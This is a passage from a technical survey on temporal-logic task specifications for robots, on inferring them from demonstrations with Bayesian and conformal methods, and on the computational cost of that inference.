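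Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds numerical thresholds on probability. The formula P≥0.95(¬red U yellow) requires a probability of at least 0.95 that the robot reaches a charger (yellow) without first touching lava (red). In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) cite earlier work that used PCTL to make learning from demonstrations safer, but object that PCTL does not handle continuous spaces or time intervals.

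Thresholds are also hard to infer from a few demonstrations. The probability of five successes in five attempts is 0.77 if the demonstrator succeeds 95% of the time and 0.59 if the rate is 90%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so five successes are weak evidence for the higher threshold. A threshold is also still a yes-or-no condition, so a policy that succeeds 99% of the time satisfies a 90% threshold no better than one that succeeds 95% of the time.

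### Does "win the race" imply "run as fast as possible"?

Every run that satisfies a formula has the value 1, so maximising that value does not favour a 4-move trip to the charger over a 14-move one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that two-valued rewards cannot encode every possible reward, such as "run as fast as possible", but argue that a two-valued task can often produce the same behaviour. For example, a runner who wants only to win will still go as fast as possible if there is some probability of entering a losing state at each step.

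This works if every step carries the same independent risk h of losing. A run of T steps then wins with probability (1 − h)^T, which falls as T rises, so the policy most likely to win is also the fastest. The table compares a runner who covers a course in 10 steps with a walker who needs 20, for various invented values of h.

| Risk of losing at each step | Runner wins | Walker wins |
|---|---|---|
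| 2% for both | 0.817 | 0.668 |
| one in a million for both | 0.99999 | 0.99998 |
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 3% when running, 1% when walking | 0.737 | 0.818 |

With no risk, the preference for speed disappears. With a tiny risk, the preference remains, but a planner that estimates probabilities by simulation would probably miss it. If running is riskier than walking, the policy most likely to win is to walk, even though there is some risk at every step. The reply must therefore also assume that hurrying does not itself cause too many losses. It also fails against a rival who always finishes at step 25, because the runner and the walker would then both win.

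In the case that works, the risk acts as a discount factor. A reward of 1 at the finish, discounted by a factor of 1 − h per step, also has the value (1 − h)^T. The preference for speed therefore comes from the environment rather than the formula, and it changes when the environment does. This is a problem for proponents who value formulas for preserving a task's meaning on a new map.

Inference has a related problem. Suppose someone demonstrates a hurried delivery three times, in 10, 11 and 12 steps, and the candidate class includes deadlines. The 2017 score favours the strictest rule that all three runs satisfy, so among deadlines it picks "deliver within 12 steps". A robot following this rule has no reason to prefer 9 steps to 12 on a map where 9 are possible. If the shortest route takes 13 steps, every run fails and the robot has no reason to hurry at all.

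Subramani and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. In a world without chance, a deterministic policy produces a single run, and an LTL formula assigns that run 0 or 1, so no formula can strictly rank three such policies. The race argument relies on chance because chance allows values between 0 and 1.

### Degrees of satisfaction in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) defines how strongly a formula holds or fails, as well as whether it is true. Its basic statements compare measured quantities with thresholds, as in "the distance to the person is at least 1 metre", and its temporal operators have time limits. Each formula has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. For a basic statement, this is the margin by which the statement holds. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, "always" takes the smallest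 value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

If a robot is 3, 2, 1.2 and then 2.5 metres from a person, the robustness of "always at least 1 metre away" is 0.2. A near miss at 0.9 metres gives −0.1, while a collision gives −1. But a robot that stays 1.2 metres away throughout also scores 0.2, because the score depends only on the smallest distance.

The larger difficulty is how to combine requirements measured in different units, such as distance and acceleration. Puranic and colleagues assume that the range of each robustness value is known and rescale them all to a common range. A person supplies the specifications, and the demonstrations determine the relative weight of each. When training the policy, they maximise

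(sum of the robustness values) − λ · (sum of the differences between every pair of values),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. One of their examples compares runs with robustness (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Both sums are 4, but the pairwise differences add up to 6 for the first run and 2 for the second. With λ = 0.5 the totals are 1 and 3, so the more balanced run wins.

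This handles trade-offs, but it loses the guarantee, which "and" provided, that every requirement is met. Take a run with robustness (5, 5, −1), which violates the last requirement, and a run with (1, 1, 1), which satisfies all three. At λ = 0.2 the first scores 9 − 0.2 · 12 = 6.6 and the second scores 3. If the last requirement is "avoid lava", touching lava is again only a penalty that other successes can outweigh. Using the smallest of the three values as the score would prevent this, but then improving the other two would not raise the score.

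### What numerical rewards cannot express

The usual numerical reward also has proven limits. It is *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the latest step, and the total is a discounted sum. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of runs. According to Subramani and colleagues' summary, the paper finds tasks of each kind that no Markovian reward captures.

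One of the proofs relies on "exclusive or", and a corridor with two junctions shows the idea. The robot turns left or right at each junction, and the two branches rejoin before the next, so that its state does not record the earlier turn. The designer prefers both policies that turn the same way twice (LL and RR) to both that do not (LR and RL). With a Markovian reward, the value of a policy is the value of its first turn plus the value of its second, so

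value(LL) + value(RR) = value(LR) + value(RL).

Suppose an agent turns left (L) or right (R) twice and should turn the same way both times. If the reward for each turn does not depend on the other turn, the rewards for LL and RR add up to the same total as those for LR and RL. LL and RR therefore cannot both be better than LR and RL, because their total would then be larger. In temporal logic, the rule is easy to write as "both turns were left or both were right".

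Skalse and Abate show that Markovian rewards, too, often cannot express the trade-offs and risks that motivate numerical rewards. They prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking is equivalent to one by a weighted sum of those rewards. This rules out putting safety first with speed only as a tie-breaker, except in degenerate cases, and it rules out judging a policy by its worst score. For example, if an agent can earn one unit of either of two rewards at each step and wants the smaller total to be as large as possible, its best choice depends on which reward it has less of so far, whereas a Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that does not depend on the past.

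Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about risk. Many people would prefer a sure 5 to a gamble that pays 11 or nothing with equal probability, although the gamble pays 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one reward's totals are a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. No Markovian reward can therefore have totals equal to the logarithm of another's. An engineer could avoid this in a world whose state records the whole history, but the resulting reward would depend on detailed knowledge of that world and would not carry over to another world.

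The person who wanted coffee reliably in ten minutes has this kind of preference. Numerical rewards can represent it only by scoring the whole run, which a formula also does, but more crudely. Under the formula "the total is at least 5", the sure option is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the gamble. Under "the total is at least 6", the gamble is better.

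Both groups of researchers define a task as a ranking of all policies, which is a demanding standard. A weaker standard would require only that one chosen policy come out best. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some Markovian reward always achieves this if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They justify the stricter standard by pointing out that training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

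Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, including LTL and reward machines (automata with rewards attached). The table applies their results, and the arguments above, to some examples.

| Required ranking | Markovian reward | LTL formula | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same turn at both junctions is better than different turns | no | yes | yes |
| three routes in a world without chance, shortest first | yes | no | yes |
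| on an endless run, never risking lava is best, and any constant risk per step is equally bad | no | yes | no |
| at least a 50% chance of reaching the charger, with no credit for more | no | no | no |
| always keeping a way back to the start, with one specification for all worlds | no | no | no |

The lava row depends on a discontinuity in the value of "always avoid lava". If a policy touches lava with probability ε at every step, then on an endless run it is certain to touch lava eventually whenever ε is positive, so the formula has the value 0 for every positive ε and 1 for ε = 0. The value of a discounted reward changes continuously with the policy, so if all the policies with positive ε tie, the policy with ε = 0 must tie with them. On runs of a fixed length T, the probability of avoiding lava is (1 − ε)^T, which is continuous in ε. A reward machine that counts steps and gives a reward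 of 1 at the end of each successful run then ranks policies exactly as the formula does. Demonstrations are finite, so this advantage of LTL has little bearing on learning from them.

For most of these purposes, reward machines are a good compromise. They can count steps, record what has happened and give partial credit. Puranic and colleagues object that reward machines greatly enlarge the state or action space and so make learning more demanding. But a planner that uses a formula's automaton has much the same problem, because it also has to track the automaton's state. A learner has the extra difficulty of inferring both the automaton and the numbers on its transitions. If it then adds two learned machines, the relative scale of their rewards matters again.

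A function that assigns any number to any whole run would cover the first three rows of the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this freedom makes inference harder, because the learner could assign 1 to the observed run and 0 to everything else. This is the numerical counterpart of the formula "the robot makes one of exactly these five runs". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the tension between expressiveness, structure and ease of computation affects every representation of preferences. Subramani and colleagues similarly find no formalism that is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

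### Concepts that nobody listed

Subramani and colleagues' comparison favours LTL in one respect, because it treats every possible transition as a proposition. In practice, an engineer chooses a short list of propositions. Jha and Rushby, for example, list only the tile colours. Their list doesn't include "wet", but ¬brown S blue can replace it as long as only water tiles make the robot wet and only drying tiles dry it.

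If we add a sprinkler that sometimes sprays a plain tile, two robots can both produce the trace plain, plain, yellow when only one of them has been sprayed. The drying rule forbids the sprayed robot to charge but allows the other to. No formula over the four colours can distinguish the two cases, nor can an automaton or a reward machine that reads the same trace. A demonstrator who is sprayed and goes to a drying tile before charging will seem to make a pointless detour. The learner may treat the detour as noise or adopt a wrong rule that happens to fit.

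In general, a rule is learnable only if any two runs with the same trace should get the same verdict. The same condition applies to reward learners with hand-picked features, such as "is wet" in the 2017 experiment. A neural network that reads camera images or a moisture sensor has an advantage because it can learn a useful feature that nobody named, but it still needs a sensor that captures the relevant information.

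Some recent work relaxes the requirement for a ready-made vocabulary. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, learn part of the meaning of geometric propositions from demonstrations. Their language has a fixed list of relations between objects, such as "close to", "touching", "enclosed in" and "left of", and each relation has adjustable parameters. Object i is left of object j by a margin κ, for example, if

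(left edge of j) − (right edge of i) − κ ≥ 0,

and the expression on the left is the robustness. Its value changes smoothly with κ, so gradient descent can adjust the margin to fit the demonstrations. The learner can find out how much clearance a person leaves between a cup and a plate, but it cannot invent "wet" or "fragile", which are not on the list.

A gradient-based learner that only maximised robustness would shrink the margin towards zero, because lowering κ always raises the robustness. The objective must also include a term that favours tight margins, just as the 2017 score favours strict formulas.

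Luo and colleagues also replace "smallest" and "largest" with smooth approximations, because the exact versions pass gradients poorly. Their smooth minimum of values x₁, x₂, ... is −τ · ln(Σ exp(−xᵢ/τ)), where τ controls the smoothing. For the margins 0.2 and 0.3, the true minimum is 0.2. The approximation gives 0.19 with τ = 0.05, but −0.44 with τ = 1, which would make a satisfied requirement appear violated. A small τ avoids this error but concentrates the gradient on the worst margin.

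Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, address propositions that have no natural margin. If "light on" is either true or false, its robustness stays at −1 until the light comes on, whether the robot's hand just misses the switch or moves away from it. They train a network on labelled demonstrations to predict, from the current state and a proposed movement, which propositions will be true after the next change. Their method then uses an automaton for the given formula to score each proposed movement by how close its predicted outcome comes to an accepting state. This provides a measure of progress without a hand-designed one for each proposition. But the vocabulary of propositions remains fixed, and the method assumes a known function that labels each state. For a restriction known only at deployment, such as a new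 area to avoid, Zoellner and colleagues use a robustness margin instead.

Propositions are also relatively easy to obtain from geometry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss concepts such as "helpful" and "novel", which no sensor measures directly. To judge whether an action was helpful, one must estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action advanced it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models might supply approximate meanings for such words, within a more structured model of human reasoning. A formula could then contain "helpful" as a proposition, but this proposition would have the same drawback as "proved" in the theorem example.

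### Preferences as a description of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with much of the criticism of Markovian rewards. They list temporal logics and reward machines among the remedies, because these can express preferences that extend over time, such as the desire to keep a promise. But they also challenge the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's assumption that people can rank every pair of options.

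In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better without regarding them as equal. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly higher income in the second country would make it the better choice, but the person may still be unable to decide. A single utility function cannot represent preferences like these, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such incomplete preferences.

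A single formula has the same defect, since it also assigns each option a number, 0 or 1. Two separate formulas, one for political freedom and one for material security, would represent the gap if nobody joined them with "and" or added up their values. Each option would satisfy one formula and violate the other. The vector-valued rewards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend work much the same way, keeping a separate number for each value. A robot that has to act would need a further rule for choosing between options that neither representation ranks.

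Their other objection is that preferences describe too little, because they record that one option is better but not why. People construct preferences from reasons, and a learner that doesn't know those reasons can't reliably predict what someone would want in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticize researchers for using "reward" to mean goals, desires and intentions alike. They note that logical specifications may suit goals better, while the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as partial plans. On Bratman's account, a formula that specifies only what must be true of the finished run would leave out how the person had decided to achieve the goal, which is part of the intention.

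They instead propose modeling a human decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then acts on a ranking that may still have gaps. Either a formula or a learned reward could serve as one of these standards, but neither would explain why the person gave one standard more weight than another on a particular occasion.

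## The case for acting on a distribution over formulas

If a learner passes on only its best formula or reward function, the planner treats that guess as certain. A few demonstrations rarely justify this. If someone lays a table several times and always puts down the dishes before the cutlery, the order may be a social convention or a coincidence. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, use this example to argue that a robot should keep both hypotheses, assign each a probability, and choose behaviour that does well across them. They call this probability distribution a *belief*.

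### Three formulas and three routes

Suppose a few demonstrations leave the charging robot's learner with three formulas. Formula A (charge and avoid lava) has probability 0.6. Formula B, which adds the drying rule to A, has probability 0.3. Formula C, which adds "visit water" to A, has probability 0.1. The robot can choose among three lava-free routes to a charger.

| Route | Satisfies A (0.6) | Satisfies B (0.3) | Satisfies C (0.1) | Satisfied belief |
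|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry all the way | yes | yes | no | 0.9 |
| through water, no drying | yes | no | yes | 0.7 |
| through water, then drying | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |

The last column shows the total probability of the formulas that each route satisfies. If the belief is accurate, this is the probability that the route does what the demonstrator wanted.

All three routes satisfy A, so a planner that keeps only A cannot distinguish between them. If it picks the route through water without drying, the robot has a 30% chance of doing the wrong thing, compared with 10% on the dry route.

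### Where the probabilities come from

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) compute a probability distribution over formulas. They consider only formulas that join three types of part with "and".

| Part | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always | G a | the hand never comes near the centrepiece |
| eventually | c ⇒ F a | if the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon ends up in its place |
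| order | c ⇒ (¬b U a) | if the menu calls for a small plate, the bowl stays off the table until that plate is down |

The condition c is a fact about the start of the run, such as the menu. An engineer supplies all the propositions, and the learner must work out which parts belong in the formula. Even this restricted class contains about 200 million formulas when there is one centrepiece to avoid, eight objects to place and orders in the form of chains.

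The prior includes each possible "always" and "eventually" part in the formula with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues try three priors for the order. The first puts all the objects in a single chain. The second shuffles the objects into a random sequence, then cuts it after each object with probability 0.3. Objects in the same piece must follow the sequence, but objects in different pieces may come in any order. The third arranges the objects in branching trees and tends to produce longer chains.

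Shah and colleagues use a likelihood that depends only on the formula, rather than modelling the world and the demonstrator. They assume that a run satisfies each part of a formula by chance with probability 1/2, independently of the other parts, so it satisfies all N parts with probability 1/2^N. A demonstration that satisfies the formula then has a likelihood proportional to 2^N. One that violates it has a likelihood proportional to a constant, which they choose so that one violating run cancels the support of four satisfying ones. This likelihood is a special case of the 2017 score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, in which the demonstrator almost always succeeds and the chance rate is 1/2^N.

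The task of placing a plate and a bowl could have the formula "place both" or the stricter formula "place both, plate first". With the random cuts, the prior gives 0.3 to no order and 0.35 to each of the two orders. Each demonstration in which the plate comes first doubles the weight of the stricter formula relative to the looser one and nearly rules out "bowl first". The stricter formula therefore has a probability of about 0.70 after one such demonstration and 0.97 after five. When Shah and colleagues tried a likelihood that ignored the number of parts, the probability went to simple, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied.

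With 200 million formulas, scoring each one is infeasible, so the program samples them. It starts from one formula, proposes another, and compares how well the two explain the demonstrations. It always moves to the new formula if the fit is better, and sometimes moves if the fit is worse, with a probability that shrinks as the fit worsens. The program draws 10,000 samples and discards the first 100. The share of the remaining samples at each formula approximates that formula's probability.

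*Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to runs labelled unacceptable. A formula with N parts can fail in 2^N − 1 ways, so if it rejects an unacceptable run, it gets a likelihood proportional to 2^N/(2^N − 1). This factor is 2 for one part, 1.14 for three and almost exactly 1 for ten. If the formula accepts the run, it gets the constant instead. An unacceptable run is strong evidence against formulas that accept it, but it hardly distinguishes between the long formulas that reject it, because the label doesn't show which part the run broke.

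### Dinner tables and air-combat exercises

In the main experiment with people, six participants set a dinner table 71 times in total, using up to eight pieces depending on the menu. Motion capture tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true rules were to keep the wrists away from a centrepiece, to place every piece the menu called for, and to put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

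With the prior that cuts a random sequence, the true formula was among the five most probable for every number of demonstrations that Shah and colleagues tried. With the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula included an extra rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule. Each violation cancels four satisfying runs, so the four violations cancelled only 16 of the 67 demonstrations that followed the rule, and a common habit looked like a requirement.

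Shah and colleagues measure success by similarity, which is the number of parts that the inferred and true formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. They report more than 90%, but a formula with that score may still serve a planner badly. The true formula has 12 parts (one "always", eight "eventually" and three "order", counting the one that puts the large plate before the bowl). A formula that lacks only one of the order parts has a similarity of 11/12, or 92%, but a robot that follows it can stack the dishes in the wrong order.

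The 2023 paper adds a much messier domain, a simulated air-combat exercise with 18 friendly aircraft and a varying number of enemies. The researchers simulated 24 exercises, and an expert acting as mission commander judged whether each had met three objectives: air superiority, destruction of a target within a time window, and friendly losses of no more than 25%. For each objective, the learner had to infer a formula that reproduced the expert's verdicts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The learners in the first three rows trained on 18 exercises, including both successes and failures, and predicted the verdicts on the other six, in rotation. Those in the last two rows trained only on successes.

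| Learner | Air superiority | Target | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference (random-cut prior) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| transformer network | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| recurrent networks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Bayesian inference, successes only | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| transformer network, successes only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

When trained on both successes and failures, the transformer did better than the Bayesian learner on two of the three objectives. When trained only on successes, the transformer classified every exercise as a success, while the Bayesian learner still detected 63% to 100% of the failures. This gives the Bayesian learner an advantage in learning from demonstrations, which mostly show success, although 24 exercises is a small sample.

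The third objective exposes a weakness of the likelihood, which rises with every additional part of a formula that successful runs satisfy. One of the supplied propositions tracked whether friendly losses had reached 25%, so a formula with a single part would have been exactly right. The learner, trained on all 24 exercises, included that part but also required that nobody fire on the strike aircraft, that those aircraft release their weapons, and that the enemy lose 75% of its fighters, because these things tended to happen in successful exercises.

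### Turning a belief into a reward

A planner acting on a belief needs a rule for comparing runs that satisfy different formulas. Shah, Li and Shah give a run +1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it violates, and offer four criteria for combining these values. The table applies them to the charging robot's three routes.

| Criterion | Reward for a run | Dry | Water, no drying | Water, then drying |
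|---|---|---|---|---|
| most likely | the value for the most probable formula | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| maximum coverage | the sum of the values for all formulas | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| minimum regret | the sum weighted by probability | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| chance constrained, with risk 0.1 | the weighted sum over the most probable formulas that together reach 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Under minimum regret, a run that satisfies a share b of the belief scores 2b − 1, so the planner ranks the routes by satisfied belief, as in the first table. Shah, Li and Shah consider minimum regret the natural choice for beliefs inferred from demonstrations. They recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from several experts, and the other two criteria when computation is limited.

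The choice matters most when no run can satisfy every formula. In one of the paper's examples, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a location that a third formula, with probability 0.8, requires the agent to visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two because that is the larger number of formulas. Minimum regret satisfies the third instead. Maximum coverage also depends on how the learner writes its candidates. If the list contains the two equivalent versions of the drying rule as separate entries, the rule counts twice.

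To plan, Shah, Li and Shah build an automaton for each formula and run them all in parallel. The combined automaton records the state of each one and gives the reward once every formula has been satisfied or violated. It is a reward machine, so standard reinforcement learning can use it. For the charging robot, A needs three automaton states and B and C need five each, which would give 75 combinations. Only eight can occur, because the formulas overlap. For instance, touching lava violates all three at once, and no run can satisfy B while violating A.

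Minimum regret can lead a planner to risk violating every formula in order to satisfy one that is probably false. In the example, the best route takes the robot into the water to satisfy C, which is probably false. Suppose that this route passes close to lava and that wind pushes the robot into the lava with probability r, which violates all three formulas. The expected satisfied belief is then 1 − r, against 0.9 for a dry route with no such risk, so the planner prefers the water as long as r is below 10%. It would therefore accept a 9% chance of touching lava to satisfy C, whereas a planner that kept only A would take the dry route.

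The weighted sum is a numerical reward for whole runs, and it brings back the trade-offs that formulas were meant to exclude. An engineer could prevent the trade-off here by requiring the planner to first minimize the risk of lava and then compare satisfied belief only among the remaining routes, but someone has to decide which requirements get this priority.

### The robot sets the table

Shah, Li and Shah tested their planner on the dinner-table task, using the belief that the Bayesian learner had formed from 30 demonstrations. They chose this belief because it was the most uncertain one available. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. In simulation, the robot chose which object to place next, and each attempt succeeded 80% of the time. After training, they ran each policy 20 times on a physical robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

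| Criterion | Formulas kept | States of the combined automaton | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| chance constrained, risk 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| chance constrained, risk 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

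The most probable formula lacked one of the true order rules. The policy trained on it broke the rules in about half of the simulated runs, as expected if it placed the two pieces in that rule in a random order. This is direct evidence for the third view, because the same learner and demonstrations led to reliable behaviour once the planner used a few more formulas.

The version with three formulas worked even though none of the three was the true one, presumably because one of them contained the missing rule. A planner that satisfies several overlapping formulas at once will obey the true rule if any of them implies it.

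This caution makes the policy less flexible. Eight objects can be placed in 40,320 orders, of which 6,720 follow the true rules. The minimum-regret policy used fewer than a third of those 6,720 because it also obeyed rules that nobody had intended. This matters little when placing objects on a table, but it could matter more where an unnecessary rule excludes the only feasible plan or a much more efficient one.

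The comparison is limited because it used one task and one belief. Shah, Li and Shah chose the most uncertain belief, a case where acting on a distribution could help a lot. If the true formula had been the most probable one, the simplest policy would also have done well.

Another objection is the size of the combined automaton, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of formulas. Here 25 formulas needed only about 16 times as many states as one, because most of them shared parts. The chance-constrained version with three formulas needed less than twice as many states as the single formula and removed nearly all the violations, so a planner may not need the whole belief to get most of the benefit.

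### Rules that get no probability at all

A belief assigns probability only to formulas in the candidate class. If the true formula is outside that class, its prior probability is zero, and by Bayes' rule it stays zero no matter which demonstrations are observed.

The drying rule is such a case. The template of Shah and colleagues requires a condition to be settled at the start of the run, but the charging robot gets wet along the way. The closest order part is "cross a brown tile before charging", which wrongly forbids a dry robot from going straight to the charger. Given enough demonstrations, some dry and some wet, the learner would reject that rule and put nearly all its probability on A. It would then be confident but wrong, and minimum regret would be no safer than planning with A alone. The belief of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore assumes a richer candidate class, such as the 930 specifications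 of the 2017 experiment.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the templates limit what their learner can express and suggest adding common patterns to the library. An engineer could also reserve some probability for "none of these". That would show the robot's uncertainty, but it would not help the planner choose a route, because "none of these" has no automaton.

### Whether the numbers deserve trust

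A learner's beliefs are *calibrated* if the formulas it gives a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. The likelihood used by Shah and colleagues gives reason to doubt that its results are calibrated, because it treats the parts of a formula as independent coin flips. A formula that puts eight objects in a fixed sequence has 28 order parts, one for every pair, so a single demonstration multiplies its weight by 2^28, or about 268 million. But eight objects have only 40,320 possible orders, so someone who placed them at random would get the right one with probability 1 in 40,320. The method therefore overstates the evidence from each demonstration by a factor of more than 6,000, and these factors multiply across demonstrations.

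The defence of acting on a distribution over formulas is that the exact probabilities often don't matter. If some run satisfies every formula in the belief, minimum regret selects it whatever their probabilities are, as it does with the route through water and then over a drying tile. The probabilities affect the choice when formulas conflict, when satisfying one of them adds risk, or when the planner drops the improbable ones. Overconfidence is harmful in those cases, and also before planning if the sampler never visits a formula that deserved a probability of a few per cent. The similarity and F1 scores that Shah and colleagues report don't measure calibration.

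*Conformal prediction* is a general method for attaching a reliable error rate to a model's output. A developer sets aside labelled examples and scores each one by how badly the model fits its true label. To cover the truth 90% of the time with 99 examples, the developer takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new example, the method returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold. This set contains the true label with probability at least 0.9 if the new example comes from the same source as the old ones.

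Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, build this procedure into the training of a signal temporal logic formula that separates successful runs from failed ones. One of their tasks was to place block A in a basket, then block B, without crossing a barrier. With 2,000 labelled runs, the formula misclassified 2.2% of the test runs, compared with 5.4% for the same network without conformal training. The formula requires block A to stay inside a box from step 24 to step 38 and has no condition on block B. Li and colleagues regard this as a simplified but sufficient description. It is sufficient for sorting their runs, but a robot that planned to satisfy it could leave block B on the table.

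The guarantee covers the labels of runs, so it can hold for a formula that omits half of the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) state this limit in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*. Their classifier learns several formulas, describes each class by which of them a run should satisfy and which it should violate, and picks the class whose description the run contradicts least. Suppose runs in class 1 should satisfy the first formula and violate the second, and runs in class 2 should do the reverse. A run with robustness −0.1 on the first formula and −3 on the second contradicts class 1 by 0.1 and class 2 by 3. The classifier correctly chooses class 1, although the run violates the first formula, which class 1 requires it to satisfy. Wang and colleagues therefore report how often runs satisfy the formulas of their class separately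 from accuracy, and they find that the two differ in naval, synthetic and robot data. They also compute a separate threshold for each class, because a single threshold can reach 90% coverage overall while covering a difficult class much less often.

Work on translating written instructions comes closer to what a planner needs. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) constructs sets of LTL formulas, with a guarantee about the formula itself. The guarantee relies on the user picking the correct formula when a set contains more than one. It also relies on a calibration set of instructions with known formulas, drawn from the same source as the new instruction.

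A similar guarantee for demonstrations would require many demonstrated tasks whose true formulas are known. Researchers can produce these in simulation by programming an agent to follow formulas they wrote, as Shah and colleagues did to test their priors. Error rates measured on such agents would apply to people only if people had similar habits and made similar mistakes.

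## How the cost of inference grows with formulas and state spaces

Testing a learner on many simulated tasks, or running it once on a large one, is practical only if inference takes little computation. The learner has to generate candidate formulas, find those that fit the demonstrations, and score them against the behaviour that the environment makes likely. A planner then has to find behaviour that satisfies the chosen formula. The computation required grows for different reasons at each step.

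| Cost | Grows with | Depends on the number of environment states? |
|---|---|---|
| number of candidates | propositions, operators, formula size | no |
| finding a candidate that fits | candidates, number and length of traces | no |
| scoring a candidate against the environment | states, actions, run length, automaton size | yes, if the score is exact |
| planning to satisfy a formula | states, actions, automaton size | yes |

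A learner can check whether a trace satisfies a formula without knowing anything about the world that produced it. Checking ten traces of the charging robot takes the same effort for a small grid as for a large one. The size of the world matters once the learner calculates how probable such traces were.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose the learner may use the four colours and their negations, the operators "previously", "once" and "historically", and the connectives "and", "or", "if ... then" and "since". Count a negated colour as one node. Let T(k) be the number of formulas with k nodes. Then T(1) = 8, and a larger formula either puts one of three operators in front of a formula with k − 1 nodes or joins two smaller formulas with one of four connectives:

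T(k) = 3 · T(k − 1) + 4 · [T(1) · T(k − 2) + T(2) · T(k − 3) + ... + T(k − 2) · T(1)].

| Nodes | Number of formulas | A formula of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | O yellow |
| 5 | 30,856 | H ¬red ∧ O yellow |
| 6 | 316,824 | the short version of the drying rule |
| 9 | about 546 million | the long version of the drying rule |
| 12 | about 1.05 trillion | the whole task, with the short version |

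At these sizes, each extra node multiplies the number of formulas by about twelve, though the factor depends on the vocabulary. In *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2022) estimate that the number of formulas of size k is proportional to 7^k divided by k^1.5. Many of these formulas are equivalent or absurd, but detecting that takes some computation.

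The 2017 gridworld learner avoided this growth by considering only 930 candidate formulas. Kasenberg and Scheutz searched a much larger space with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best formulas found so far. They acknowledge that this kind of search tends to find simple formulas that explain the behaviour fairly well and to miss complex ones that explain it better.

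### Finding a small formula that fits

Most theoretical work on how much computation inference needs studies a simpler problem than learning from demonstrations. The learner receives traces correctly labelled as successes or failures and must find a formula that accepts every success and rejects every failure. If no trace has both labels, a formula that lists the successful traces always works, so the difficulty comes from requiring the formula to be small.

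This problem is *NP-complete* for many temporal languages. A computer can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding a small automaton from labelled examples is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, began the corresponding study for LTL and found that learning is NP-complete for all three fragments they considered.

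One source of difficulty is the search for the shortest formula that separates successful runs from failed ones. Suppose a delivery robot visits all 40 rooms of a building in every successful run, in varying orders, and misses a few rooms in each failed run. The formula F kitchen ∧ F office separates the two groups if every failed run misses the kitchen or the office. Finding the shortest formula of this form means finding the smallest set of rooms that includes at least one missed room from every failed run. This is a version of the *set cover problem*, which is NP-complete. Forty rooms have about 1.1 trillion subsets, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in every case.

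Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, settle which combinations of operators cause trouble. They consider every language built from "eventually", "always", "next", "and" and "or", without negation or "until". Learning takes polynomial time if the language contains none of these four pairs:

- "next" with "and";
- "next" with "or";
- "eventually" with "and";
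- "always" with "or".

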